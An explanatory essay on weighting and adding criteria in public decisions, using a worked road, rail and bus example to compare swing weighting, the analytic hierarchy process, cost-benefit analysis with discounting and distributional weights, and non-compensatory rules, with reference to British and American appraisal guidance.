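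The criteria must also be preferentially independent, which the Government Analysis Function defines as meaning that the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. The region's criteria may well fail this test. Suppose an official would give up 5,000 tonnes to bring 1,000 households within reach of work if the local economy were growing, but only 1,000 tonnes if it were stagnant, because then there would be few jobs to reach. The official's trade-off between environmental and social benefit depends on the economy, so no fixed set of weights can express it. If workshop participants answer "it depends" when asked about a trade-off, that is a warning sign that the criteria may not be independent.

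With only two criteria, there is no third to hold steady, so the theory needs another condition, named after the mathematician Kurt Reidemeister. Suppose that a rise in income from 20 to 30 million pounds exactly makes up for a particular loss of 10,000 tonnes, and so does a rise from 60 to 80 million. Roughly, the condition is that the two rises are then worth the same, so if one offsets some other loss of tonnes, the other must offset it too. Morton describes a house buyer who breaks this condition. In a cheap house, the buyer would use extra space for parties, but in an expensive one, the buyer would have no money left for parties and the space would only need cleaning.

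Analysts can often fix such a failure by choosing better criteria. Morton gives the example of a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but doesn't much care about having both. The analyst can replace the two criteria with one, facilities for exercise. Similarly, the region could count low-income households in which somebody finds a job, instead of households that could reach a job. Sometimes adding is the wrong operation. The QALY multiplies years of life by their quality, because extending a life by zero years is worth nothing, however good the person's health would be.

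Finally, each column must measure strength of preference. A gain of 40 points must be worth twice as much as a gain of 20, wherever on the scale the gains occur. The region's economic score rises in a straight line with income, which is convenient, but people may not value income that way. Analysts can check by bisection, asking someone which income level splits the range from 20 million to 90 million pounds into two equally valuable steps. If the answer is 45 million, returns are diminishing, because the first 25 million are worth as much as the next 45 million. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

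Even good scores of this kind can only be used to compare differences. The rail line's 50.0 is one and a half times the small road scheme's 33.3, but that doesn't mean the rail line is one and a half times as good, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary.

### Asking people for weights

The standard way to obtain weights that fit their scales is swing weighting. A "swing" is the improvement from the worst level on a criterion to the best. With all four policies in the table, the region's workshop could go like this:

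1. The facilitator describes an imaginary policy with the worst result in every column: 20 million pounds a year, 10,000 tonnes avoided and 2,000 households connected.
2. Participants may raise one result to the best in its column (90 million pounds, 80,000 tonnes or 5,000 households). They say which they would raise first, second and third. Suppose they choose economy, then social benefit, then environment.
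3. They compare the swings in size. Suppose they value the social swing seven-eighths as much as the economic one, and the environmental swing five-eighths as much.
4. The facilitator divides 1, 0.875 and 0.625 by their sum, 2.5. The weights are 0.40 for economy, 0.35 for social benefit and 0.25 for environment.

Trade-off questions are another way to get the same numbers. The facilitator offers two imaginary policies with equal access to work. One earns 90 million pounds and avoids 10,000 tonnes, and the other earns 20 million and avoids 80,000. The participants should prefer the first, since they valued the economic swing more. The facilitator then lowers its income until they no longer mind which policy they get. If their earlier answers were accurate, that happens at 63.75 million, which is five-eighths of the way from 20 to 90. At that point they value the extra 70,000 tonnes avoided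 as much as the extra 43.75 million pounds, which works out at 625 pounds a tonne.

If they stop at 50 million instead, they have priced a tonne at about 430 pounds and contradicted themselves. Mathematically equivalent questions can feel quite different, so Morton recommends asking in several ways. Other participants may find no exact stopping point and say that any figure from 50 to 75 million leaves them unable to choose. Someone who regards the choice as hard should give a range like this, but the method accepts only one number. The usual remedy is to pick one and test the others later.

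Many people dislike putting numbers on their values. The MACBETH method lets them describe each difference in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and software then looks for scores that fit the descriptions. As in swing weighting, participants compare stated improvements rather than the names of criteria. IPBES's *Multi-Attribute Value Theory (MAVT)*, a guidance page from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, calls methods that skip such comparisons "prey to abuse", because users tend to enter each criterion's general importance regardless of its units or range.

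Properly measured weights look odd to outsiders. A minister may ask why safety has such a low weight, and the true answer, that the options differ little on safety, sounds like an excuse. Morton suggests speaking of the weight of a swing instead of the weight of a criterion.

### How a losing option can change the winner

The workshop's weights apply to scales that run from 0 for the worst option present to 1 for the best. On those scales, the road scores 1 for economy, 0 for environment and 0.667 for social benefit, because its 4,000 households are two-thirds of the way from 2,000 to 5,000. Its weighted total is 0.633. The railway scores 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.600, so the road ranks first.

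Suppose an analyst deletes D, the small road scheme, from the spreadsheet because the bus network dominates it. D could not have won, but it had the lowest social score. Without it, the worst result in that column is the road's 4,000 households, so when the spreadsheet rescales the column, the road's social score drops from 0.667 to 0 and its total falls to 0.400. The railway stays at 0.600 and wins, with the buses second on 0.454.

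Decision analysts call this a rank reversal. It happens because the social weight stayed at 0.35 while the swing it described shrank from 3,000 households to 1,000. Each household now counts three times as much:

| Scales | Weights (economy, environment, social) | Implied value of a household | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of four options | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | £20,400 a year | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.570 |
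| Worst to best after deleting D | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | £61,250 a year | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.454 |
| Fixed, 0 to 100 points | 0.27, 0.17, 0.56 | £20,400 a year | 0.485 | 0.469 | 0.455 |

The last row converts the workshop's answers to the region's original scales, on which a point always stands for the same amount. The road wins again, and deleting D makes no difference, because no score depends on which options are in the table. The Government Analysis Function calls these scales "global" and calls scales that run from the worst option to the best "local". Analysts can also keep local scales and ask participants for the weights again whenever the list of options changes. Consistent participants will then rate the smaller social swing at a third of its former value, and the road will stay ahead.

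The light-touch method in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* uses local scales and lets analysts discard dominated options after scoring but before weighting. This is safe if everyone keeps track of which swing they are weighing. If the scores still cover the full table's range of 3,000 households, but the facilitator asks about the 1,000-household range among the remaining options, the social column will get too little weight and the final chart won't show the error.

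### The analytic hierarchy process

The best-known alternative to swing weighting is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Participants compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1, for equally important, to 9, for extremely more important. In an example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, the first of three criteria is 5 times as important as the second and 9 times as important as the third, and the second is 3 times as important as the third. An analyst can calculate weights by multiplying each criterion's answers together (counting 1 for its comparison with itself), taking the cube root, and dividing each root by the sum of all three. The resulting weights are 0.751, 0.178 and 0.070. Saaty's own calculation uses more advanced matrix algebra and gives the same figures here. Participants then compare the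 options in pairs on each criterion, and a weighted sum combines the results.

People find these comparisons easy, and the extra answers can be used to check consistency. The example would fail a strict check. If the first criterion is 5 times as important as the second, and the second 3 times as important as the third, the first should be 15 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9. The department lists this conflict among the method's weaknesses, along with the lack of a theoretical basis for assigning these numbers to words like "strongly".

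A more serious complaint is that participants judge the importance of criteria before anyone has fixed the scales. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that the resulting rankings are arbitrary and proposed fixing the method by combining it with the theory that Keeney and Raiffa used. Judging weights before fixing scales also produces rank reversals. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear first reported one in AHP in 1983, when adding a copy of an existing option changed the order of the others.

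Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that a rank reversal can be legitimate. They borrow the example of a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats in a shop. When the clerk finds a second copy of her favourite, she buys the other hat to avoid meeting somebody wearing the same one. When uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend an "ideal mode", which measures added options against the best of the original ones and leaves existing scores unchanged. They also reject the premise that weights are only scaling constants, arguing that criteria can acquire an importance independent of any particular set of options. They add that a method should tolerate some inconsistency because real judgements contain it.

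A reversal makes sense in the hat story because the shopper cares about being the only one with her hat, and the second copy changes that. Deleting the small road scheme changes nothing about the road or the railway, so a reversal there is a fault. The ideal mode removes that fault, but it does not answer Dyer's objection, because participants still have to say how important the environment is without knowing how many tonnes the "ideal" option avoids. An official might sincerely call the environment three times as important as the economy and still refuse to pay the price per tonne that follows. For public decisions, where somebody has to defend that price, the critics have the better case.

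### Why the bus network can never win

The bus network has come second or third in every calculation so far. No choice of weights can put it first.

The point halfway between the road and the railway scores (90 + 20) ÷ 2 = 55 for economy, (10 + 80) ÷ 2 = 45 for environment and (40 + 50) ÷ 2 = 45 for social benefit. The buses score 50, 40 and 45, so their weighted total is lower than the halfway point's unless all the weight is on social benefit. The halfway point's total is the average of the road's and the railway's totals, so at least one of those must also be higher than the buses' total. If all the weight is on social benefit, the railway beats the buses by 50 to 45. The buses therefore never come first, whatever the weights.

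Yet no option in the table dominates the bus network. The halfway point between the road and the railway beats it, but nobody can build half of each and get half the benefits of each. A national ministry with 20 identical regions could build ten roads and ten railways, get average scores of 55, 45 and 45, and do better than with 20 bus networks. A method that passes over the buses therefore works well for the ministry. A region that builds only one project can't get that average. Its people might reasonably choose the buses because the road does so little for the climate and the railway so little for incomes, and the weighted sum can't represent that reason.

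Rescaling the columns doesn't help the buses as long as each scale stays a straight line, because a halfway point remains halfway, but diminishing returns can. Leaving D out, suppose officials judge that going from the railway's 20 million pounds to 50 million is worth 60 percent of going from 20 million to 90 million, and that going from the road's 10,000 tonnes to 40,000 is worth 60 percent of going from 10,000 to 80,000. With half the weight on economy and a quarter on each of the other criteria, the buses then score 57.5, against 50 for both the road and the railway. A straight-line scale that nobody checked can thus exclude a compromise before anyone discusses weights.

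### Optimisers that search by changing weights

In engineering and machine learning, software often searches thousands or millions of possible designs. Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number for the software to maximise, and its most common form is a weighted sum. To see the range of trade-offs, users repeat the search with different weights. If the region did this, it would get the road or the railway every time, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

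The general result is a pair of theorems, which *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates for the design of structures. If all the weights are positive, the option that wins the weighted sum is on the Pareto frontier. The converse holds only under a convexity condition, which in practice means the frontier has no dents. With two criteria, each option is a point on a graph, with better results up and to the right. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and the winner is the first option the line touches as it moves in from the top right. The line can touch any point where the frontier bulges outwards, but it can't reach into a dent at any slope.

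A perfectly straight frontier is a borderline case. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through an example with two objectives. Every point on the frontier ties at one pair of weights, and an end point scores best at any other pair. A user who moves the weight slider slowly would therefore see the answer jump from one end point to the other.

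Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model towards several goals at once. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) criticises the common practice of summing rewards with fixed weights, because this misses the non-convex parts of the frontier. It proposes changing the weights during training.

Other formulas can pick options in the dents. One minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best result on each criterion. With equal weights, the road's largest shortfall is 70 points (on environment), the railway's is also 70 (on economy) and the buses' is 40, so this formula picks the buses. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), a study of route planning, shows that with three objectives, the largest weighted shortfall of a weighted sum's choice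 is at most three times the smallest available. In the region's case the ratio is 70 to 40, or 1.75.

A conversational interface doesn't remove the limitation. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a tool developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, in which a language model turns requests in ordinary words into settings for an optimiser and explains the translation. Users no longer have to invent weights, which Ceyhan considers hard to interpret even for people willing to supply them, but they can reach only the solutions that the optimiser's formulas can reach. If a tool like this used only weighted sums, a councillor who asked for "something more balanced" would never see the bus network, however they phrased the request. Ceyhan therefore includes other formulas. In a trial on past courier assignments, the language model also mistranslated some preferences, which is a reason to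 let users see and correct the settings.

### The case for adding up

Despite all this, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends the additive model for most public decisions and says it has long provided robust and effective support. Part of the appeal is consistency. Each option gets a single total, so the model can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If all the weights are positive, an option can't come first when another is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Herlitz fears that two offices can lose value between them when each settles its own hard choices, but this can't happen if both use the same weights on the same fixed scales.

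A weighted sum can also be checked. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which a small change of weights switches the winner, but the example contains a discrepancy. The option that wins after the change scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next. The switch depends on the 80, because with 40 that option would lose under both sets of weights. A reader can find this by hand in a few minutes, but could hardly check a decision that a committee reached by general discussion in the same way.

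It is just as easy to test how sensitive the result is to the weights. Of all possible combinations of weights for the region, the road wins in seven-sixteenths and the railway in the rest. This measure is crude because nobody holds most of those combinations, but the same arithmetic gives a more useful one. If connecting a household is worth 10,000 pounds a year, the road wins when a tonne is worth less than about 857 pounds, and the railway wins above that. Councillors who can't name a price may still agree that it lies between 200 and 600 pounds, and then the road wins for all of them. If their range is 500 to 1,200 pounds, the total doesn't settle the choice, and the analysts should tell them so. Morton thinks that no right answer exists when objectives conflict, and that the purpose of the method is therefore this kind of exploration.

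However, varying the weights tests only what weights can change. If councillors vary them and the road comes out ahead every time, they have good grounds for preferring it to the railway at those weights. But they have not tested the road against the buses, because the buses would have lost whatever weights they tried.

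## Should everything be converted into money?

In a cost-benefit analysis, analysts price every effect they can and add up the results in pounds. The total is still a weighted sum, with prices as the weights, so no set of prices can put the bus network (C) first. A workshop's weights come from the views of the people in the room, but prices are supposed to be based on evidence of what people give up to get things, and every department can use the same ones.

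### From a list of effects to a total

The procedure has four steps:

1. *List the effects.* Analysts record what each option does and to whom. HM Treasury has them leave out some effects that a project's promoters like to mention. They don't count the extra spending of newly paid builders, because almost any public spending produces it, and they normally assume that whoever takes a new job leaves another one. The region would have to show that the road's 90 million pounds came from, say, higher productivity and not from jobs that moved over from the next county.
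2. *Value them.* Market prices come first, minus taxes and subsidies. Where no market exists, analysts look for people's willingness to pay, the most they would give up for a benefit. They can infer it from behaviour, such as how much more a house costs near a park, or ask in a survey. HM Treasury allows surveys only when good evidence from behaviour is lacking, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.
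3. *Discount.* Effects in later years count for less.
4. *Add.* Benefits minus costs give the net present value, which analysts report beside the benefit-cost ratio.

Suppose the region's four policies cost the same, so that costs can't affect the order, and suppose the analysts use invented prices of 250 pounds for a tonne of carbon dioxide and 2,000 pounds a year for connecting a household. In millions of pounds a year, the benefits are:

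| Option | Income | Carbon | Access to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: road widening | 90 | 2.5 | 8 | 100.5 |
| C: bus network | 50 | 10 | 9 | 69.0 |
| D: small road scheme | 45 | 8.75 | 4 | 57.75 |
| B: rail line | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50.0 |

The railway ranks last, behind even the small road scheme, which yields 70 million pounds more income. The railway's extra 1,000 households are worth 2 million pounds, so to match the road, its extra 70,000 tonnes would have to be worth 68 million pounds, or about 971 pounds per tonne.

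The invented carbon price is close to the official British one. The government's 2021 carbon values put a tonne emitted in 2026 at 264 pounds in 2020 prices, with a range from 132 to 396. HM Treasury bases these values on the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet Britain's legal targets, not on the damage a tonne does. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage in 2023, at about 190 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020, but since 2025 the White House has told agencies not to price greenhouse gases unless a law requires it. The road wins easily at any of these prices.

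### What is a benefit in thirty years worth today?

Analysts discount a future benefit by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. A million pounds in 30 years counts as £356,000 today at a rate of 3.5 percent, or £412,000 at 3 percent.

Britain has just moved from the higher rate to the lower. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, explain that the old rate came from the formula

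r = δ + μg + L.

Here δ is a preference for the present as such (0.5 percent), g is expected growth in consumption per person (2 percent), μ is the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer (1), and L is an allowance for catastrophes (1 percent). The growth figure was the British average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom lowered it to 1.5 percent, raised μ to 1.25 and replaced L with a deduction of half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875 percent. After comparing this with bond yields and other evidence, they settled on 2 percent and added a percentage point for the risk that a project's benefits are smallest when the country is poorest. According to the University of York (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, adopted the resulting 3 percent in the Budget, and the government will review the rate every five years.

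Better forecasts can improve the estimate of g, but δ is partly an ethical judgement. A positive δ means a person's well-being counts for less simply because it comes later. Freeman and Groom note that some accounts of welfare set δ at zero and deal with fairness between generations separately. They left δ unchanged because good evidence on public opinion is scarce.

If the region's benefits are the same every year, discounting shrinks all four totals in the same proportion and doesn't change their order. It can change the order when the timing differs. At 1,000 pounds a tonne, the railway leads the road by 110 million pounds a year to 108 million. If the railway opens a year after the road and runs for the same number of years, discounting at 3 percent reduces its 110 million to 106.8 million, and the road leads. The railway would keep its lead only at a rate below about 1.85 percent.

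### Could the winners pay the losers?

A higher total doesn't mean that everybody gains. Economists usually defend choosing the higher total with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose the road's 90 million pounds is the net result of a 95 million gain for drivers and firms and a 5 million loss for shopkeepers on the bypassed high street. The road passes the test because the winners could give the shopkeepers 5 million and still be 90 million better off.

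The test doesn't require them to do so, and hypothetical compensation doesn't help the shopkeepers. Defenders reply that a government builds many projects, so people who lose from one will gain from another, and that taxes and benefits are better than road schemes for correcting the distribution. That is a fair answer if losses are scattered, but not if the same neighbourhood gets the bypass, the incinerator and the bus cuts.

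The test also has a technical flaw. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the test and, after the change is made, reversing it can pass too. This can happen because what people would pay depends on what they own, and the change alters who owns what.

### Putting distribution back in

One remedy is to count a pound for more when it goes to someone poor. HM Treasury gives a formula for this, using incomes adjusted for household size:

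weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3.

A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and a group on twice the median gets 0.41.

Suppose the road widening's extra income goes to households on twice the median income, and the other policies' extra income goes to households on the median. The newly connected households are on half the median and would themselves pay 2,000 pounds. With carbon priced as before, the bus network comes first with 82.2 million pounds, followed by the railway with 64.6 million and the small road scheme with 63.6 million. The road widening drops from first place to last, with 58.7 million. No set of prices alone could put the buses first, but they can win here because a pound of income no longer has the same value in every row of the table.

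HM Treasury tells analysts to show weighted results beside unweighted ones. It is often hard to know who will end up with the money, since a faster road may raise rents for the people it was meant to help.

The exponent can be read as a psychological fact or as a moral view. HM Treasury calls 1.3 an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. Freeman and Groom describe it as an aversion to inequality and recommend 1.25. In the region's case, the order is the same with either figure.

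#### Two social welfare functions

A social welfare function makes the moral view explicit. It is a formula that turns the well-being of many people into one measure of how good an outcome is. If u₁ is the first person's well-being, u₂ the second's and so on, the utilitarian formula is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Prioritarians think that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They use

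W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is a function that always rises but flattens out. Take two people, let well-being be the square root of income in thousands of pounds, and let g be the natural logarithm:

| Policy | Poorer person's income | Richer person's income | Total income | Utilitarian W | Prioritarian W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | £9,000 | £169,000 | £178,000 | 3 + 13 = 16 | 3.66 |
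| Y | £25,000 | £144,000 | £169,000 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 4.09 |
| Z | £49,000 | £81,000 | £130,000 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 4.14 |

X ranks first when we add up money, Y ranks first under the utilitarian formula, and Z ranks first under the prioritarian formula. But the square root assumes that the value of extra money falls only slowly as people get richer. If we use the Treasury's 1.3 instead, Z also ranks first under the utilitarian formula. Two officials can therefore agree on a set of income weights even if one is a prioritarian and the other only thinks that extra money does little for the rich.

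Both formulas require someone to compare one person's well-being with another's on a numerical scale. They also rank the two outcomes in every pair, so they don't help anyone who thinks some outcomes can't be ranked against each other.

### The argument over prices

The best case for converting everything into money starts from opportunity cost, because whatever the region spends on one good thing, it can't spend on another. The region could build the road, pay 17.5 million pounds a year for 70,000 tonnes of cuts elsewhere at 250 pounds a tonne, and still be 52.5 million pounds a year ahead of the railway on income. That leaves up to 52,500 pounds a year for each of the 1,000 households that only the railway would connect. If the region could do all this and have money left over, the package would dominate the railway, and even people who reject any common unit should prefer it.

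Critics can answer that the extra income belongs to drivers and firms, not to the council, and that nobody has to buy the tonnes. The purchase is as hypothetical as the compensation to the shopkeepers. The argument is therefore only as strong as the region's commitment to make the purchase. An appraisal that picks the road for this reason should include the cost of that purchase.

Money also helps departments act consistently. British officials use standard prices for carbon, travel time, health and small changes in the risk of death. The last of these is a price for reducing risk, not the price of a person. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains the American version, called the value of a statistical life, with an example. If people would pay an average of 10 dollars each to lower their risk of death by 1 in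 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay a million dollars to prevent one expected death. HM Treasury argues that an appraisal without such a price would in effect treat safety as worth nothing.

Shared prices also offer some protection against special pleading, because a minister who wants a railway in their own area can't simply declare its benefits priceless. But sponsors can still make a project look better, for example by choosing how to calculate its benefit-cost ratio. A project might have benefits of 100 million pounds, costs of 50 million and extra emissions worth 10 million. Adding the emissions to the costs gives a ratio of 1.67, while subtracting them from the benefits gives 1.8. The net benefit is 40 million either way, and HM Treasury asks analysts to explain which ratio they are using.

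#### Whose willingness to pay?

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A poor household may need the bus more than anyone and still offer little for it, so a price based on that offer will understate how much the bus matters to the household. Economists can correct for this with income weighting, which gives more weight to the amounts poorer people offer, or by using a single average for everyone, as HM Treasury does for health and safety, so that a tenant's risk of death counts as much as a landlord's. Both methods work, but the resulting prices are no longer a neutral record of what the affected people would pay, because the government has decided whose wishes should count for more.

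The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected for a different reason. In the early 1980s he described asking students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, yet nearly all opposed building the resort. An economist could ask what they would pay to keep the valley undeveloped, but Sagoff thought this missed the point because the students were giving an opinion on what their country should do. Such opinions need reasons, and a person's wealth doesn't make their opinion better.

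#### Rights and species

When everything goes into one sum, enough saved travel time can outweigh the loss of a species or a violation of someone's rights. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis point out that governments rarely let this happen. HM Treasury allows legal requirements and ethical standards to exclude an option before anyone prices it, and cites the number of species harmed as an effect that analysts can count but not express in money. This is sensible, but it supports much of the critics' case, since these values are protected outside the sum. Even the British carbon price follows from Parliament's earlier decision to reach net zero by 2050.

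Prices also work best for small changes, and it is hard to say what anyone would pay to keep a whole climate stable. In its *IFoA response to EAC inquiry on HM Treasury*, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries calls cost-benefit analysis alone inadequate for climate and nature and asks for scenario analysis as well. Freeman and Groom, who are not opposed to the method, want the government to analyse welfare directly for its largest and longest projects instead of relying on a standard schedule of discount rates.

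### British practice after the 2025 review

The British government reviewed its appraisal rules after complaints that they disadvantaged some parts of the country. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that the method itself favoured certain regions, but identified six other problems, including how much weight decision-makers put on benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* restates the response to that problem, which is that the guidance doesn't endorse minimum ratios and a ratio below one isn't automatically poor value. The revised guidance of February 2026 likewise allows a project whose priced benefits fall short of its costs to go ahead if its unpriced benefits are large enough. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance on differences between places,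 only a promise of more research and pilots.

The revised guidance keeps multi-criteria analysis with swing weights for the long list, and HM Treasury wants an expert facilitator to support anyone who uses it. The guidance advises against simple weighting and scoring altogether, which it says "lacks an objective basis". A council that gave each of its three criteria a weight of one third would be ignoring that advice.

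HM Treasury says that analysts who can't price an effect should measure it in another unit or, if they can't do that either, describe it in words. Where the main benefit has no price, as in defence, they can compare each option's cost with what it delivers. The results go into a summary table with separate columns for the money totals, the unpriced effects, the public finances and the distribution of gains and losses.

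An effect in the unpriced column adds nothing to the total, as if its price were zero. If the region's analysts had no price for access to work, the road would score 92.5 million pounds, the buses 60 million, the small road scheme 53.75 million and the railway 40 million. HM Treasury's answer is to calculate the switching value, the figure at which the recommendation would change. With carbon at 250 pounds a tonne, the railway scores higher than the road only if connecting a household is worth more than 52,500 pounds a year. Officials who have no price for access can still judge whether it is worth more than that.

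### American rules and the price of clean air

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on analysing regulations. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but the budget office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 circular sets discount rates of 3 and 7 percent for future effects, while the 2023 circular's rate started at 2 percent and fell to 1.1 percent for effects in the late 22nd century, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A million dollars of benefit in 30 years counts as 552,000 dollars at 2 percent and 131,000 at 7.

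The 2023 version also had fuller guidance on who gains and who loses. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for the government, still thinks the 2003 text needs updating, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). As of Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the administration had left a similar 2023 circular on federal spending, A-94, in force, so an agency might have judged a rule and a grant with the same effects by different standards.

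A larger change came on 12 January 2026, when the EPA, in a rule on gas turbines, stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2026). Echoing a long-standing criticism of cost-benefit analysis, the agency argues that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that leaving out a price doesn't mean ignoring the effect, and the agency plans to resume pricing once its models are rigorous enough.

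Resources for the Future, a research organisation whose economists have worked on these valuations for decades, replies that the EPA had long published ranges and sensitivity tests along with its central estimates, in line with the reinstated 2003 circular. The stronger objection is that the EPA applied its doubts only to the benefits. It still priced the turbine rule's costs to industry and gave the uncertainty in those costs six lines. Doubts about precision can justify publishing a range or leaving both costs and benefits unpriced, but they can't justify pricing only the costs, because that calculation will always count against the regulation.

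When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated the net benefit in 2032 at up to 46 billion dollars, with as much as 77 dollars of health benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply costs of about 600 million dollars, so without the health benefits the rule would show a net loss of that amount. Outside researchers can still make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of vehicle and power-plant standards at about 780 billion dollars. In many cases the law doesn't let the EPA base a standard on such totals, so they have influence mostly through public argument.

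The EPA could still distrust money values and give readers useful information by using the British switching value. The agency expected the 2024 limit to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. On that estimate, the limit would cover its costs if preventing a death were worth about 135,000 dollars, even without counting any other health benefit. But the calculation needs an estimate of deaths prevented, and Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule, whether in money or other terms.

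## Which ranking methods stop one gain from cancelling any loss?

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can cancel any loss on another. With equal weights, a road that avoided no emissions would still beat the railway if it earned more than 110 million pounds a year. Adding up money values works the same way. People who think no amount of income should make up for a terrible result elsewhere need a different kind of rule. Several exist, but they don't all rank the same policy first for the region.

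### Floors

The simplest rule sets a minimum score for every criterion. Suppose the region requires at least 30 points on each, which means 30 million pounds a year, 30,000 tonnes and 3,000 households. The road widening (A) fails on environment, the rail line (B) on economy and the small road scheme (D) on social benefit. Only the bus network (C) passes, although no weighted sum could put it first.

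The height of the floor determines which policies remain. Any common floor above 20 and up to 40 leaves only the buses, while a floor of 15 removes only the road and a floor of 45 removes all four policies. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts floors that come from outside the analysis, such as a safety standard that would rule out an option anywhere, but warns of bias when people choose the floor after seeing the scores. For example, an official who wanted the buses could propose a floor of 30, which would leave only them. A rival could propose the opposite filter, which keeps any option that scores at least 80 on one or more criteria. That filter keeps the road and the railway and removes the buses.

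A floor also rejects an option that narrowly misses it just as it rejects one that falls far below. It can't rank the options that pass, so officials often need a second rule to choose among them. With a floor of 15 followed by an equally weighted sum, the railway ranks first.

### Putting one value first

Lexical priority ranks the criteria instead of weighting them. The region compares its policies on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. The railway wins if environment or social benefit comes first, and the road wins if economy comes first.

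In a lexicographic ranking, lower criteria only break ties on higher ones. No gain on a lower criterion can make up for any loss on a higher one, as with the relation James Griffin called trumping. The lower criteria almost never count, because exact ties are rare when analysts measure in tonnes or pounds. The Department for Communities and Local Government says that such rules have contributed little to public decisions.

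The region could soften the rule by treating differences of less than 5,000 tonnes as ties and letting income break them, but the softened rule can fail to pick a winner. Suppose scheme X avoids 40,000 tonnes and earns 10 million pounds, Y avoids 36,000 and earns 20 million, and Z avoids 32,000 and earns 30 million. Y beats X on income, Z beats Y on income, and X beats Z on emissions, so each scheme loses to another.

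### Worst scores and geometric means

Another rule ranks each policy by its lowest score. The buses come first with 40, the railway and the small road scheme tie on 20, and the road comes last with 10. Comparing their second-lowest scores puts the railway ahead of the small road scheme, by 50 to 35.

Ranking policies by their lowest score prevents gains elsewhere from offsetting that score, but it ignores the other scores. A policy with 41 points on every criterion would beat one with 40, 100 and 100. The rule also still needs a common unit, because applying it means deciding whether 40,000 tonnes is a worse result than 4,500 households. If one environmental point stood for 2,500 tonnes, the buses' lowest score would be 16, and the railway would win with 20.

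The geometric mean is a compromise between the worst score and the ordinary average. With three criteria, it is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

geometric mean = (economy × environment × social)^(1/3).

The buses score (50 × 40 × 45)^(1/3) = 44.8, the railway 43.1, the road 33.0 and the small road scheme 31.6. Multiplying the scores favours balanced options because one low score shrinks the whole product. Higher scores elsewhere can still offset any low score except zero. The buses' lead is small, and the railway would overtake them if it earned more than 22.5 million pounds a year instead of 20 million.

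Changing the size of a point multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so it doesn't affect this ranking, but moving the zero does. If analysts counted only the tonnes avoided beyond the road's 10,000, the railway's environmental score would be 70 and the buses' 30. The railway would win, and the road's product would be zero however much it earned.

The geometric mean has exchange rates too, but they vary with the scores. For a small change, a tonne is worth 1,000 pounds times the economic score divided by the environmental score. That comes to 9,000 pounds for the road, 1,250 for the buses and 250 for the railway. It makes sense for a tonne to matter more where a policy avoids few tonnes. It is harder to explain to the public why a tonne is worth 36 times as much for the road as for the railway, when its effect on the climate is the same.

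#### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme ran into this problem in 2010. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the change of formula:

old index = (health + education + income) ÷ 3

new index = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

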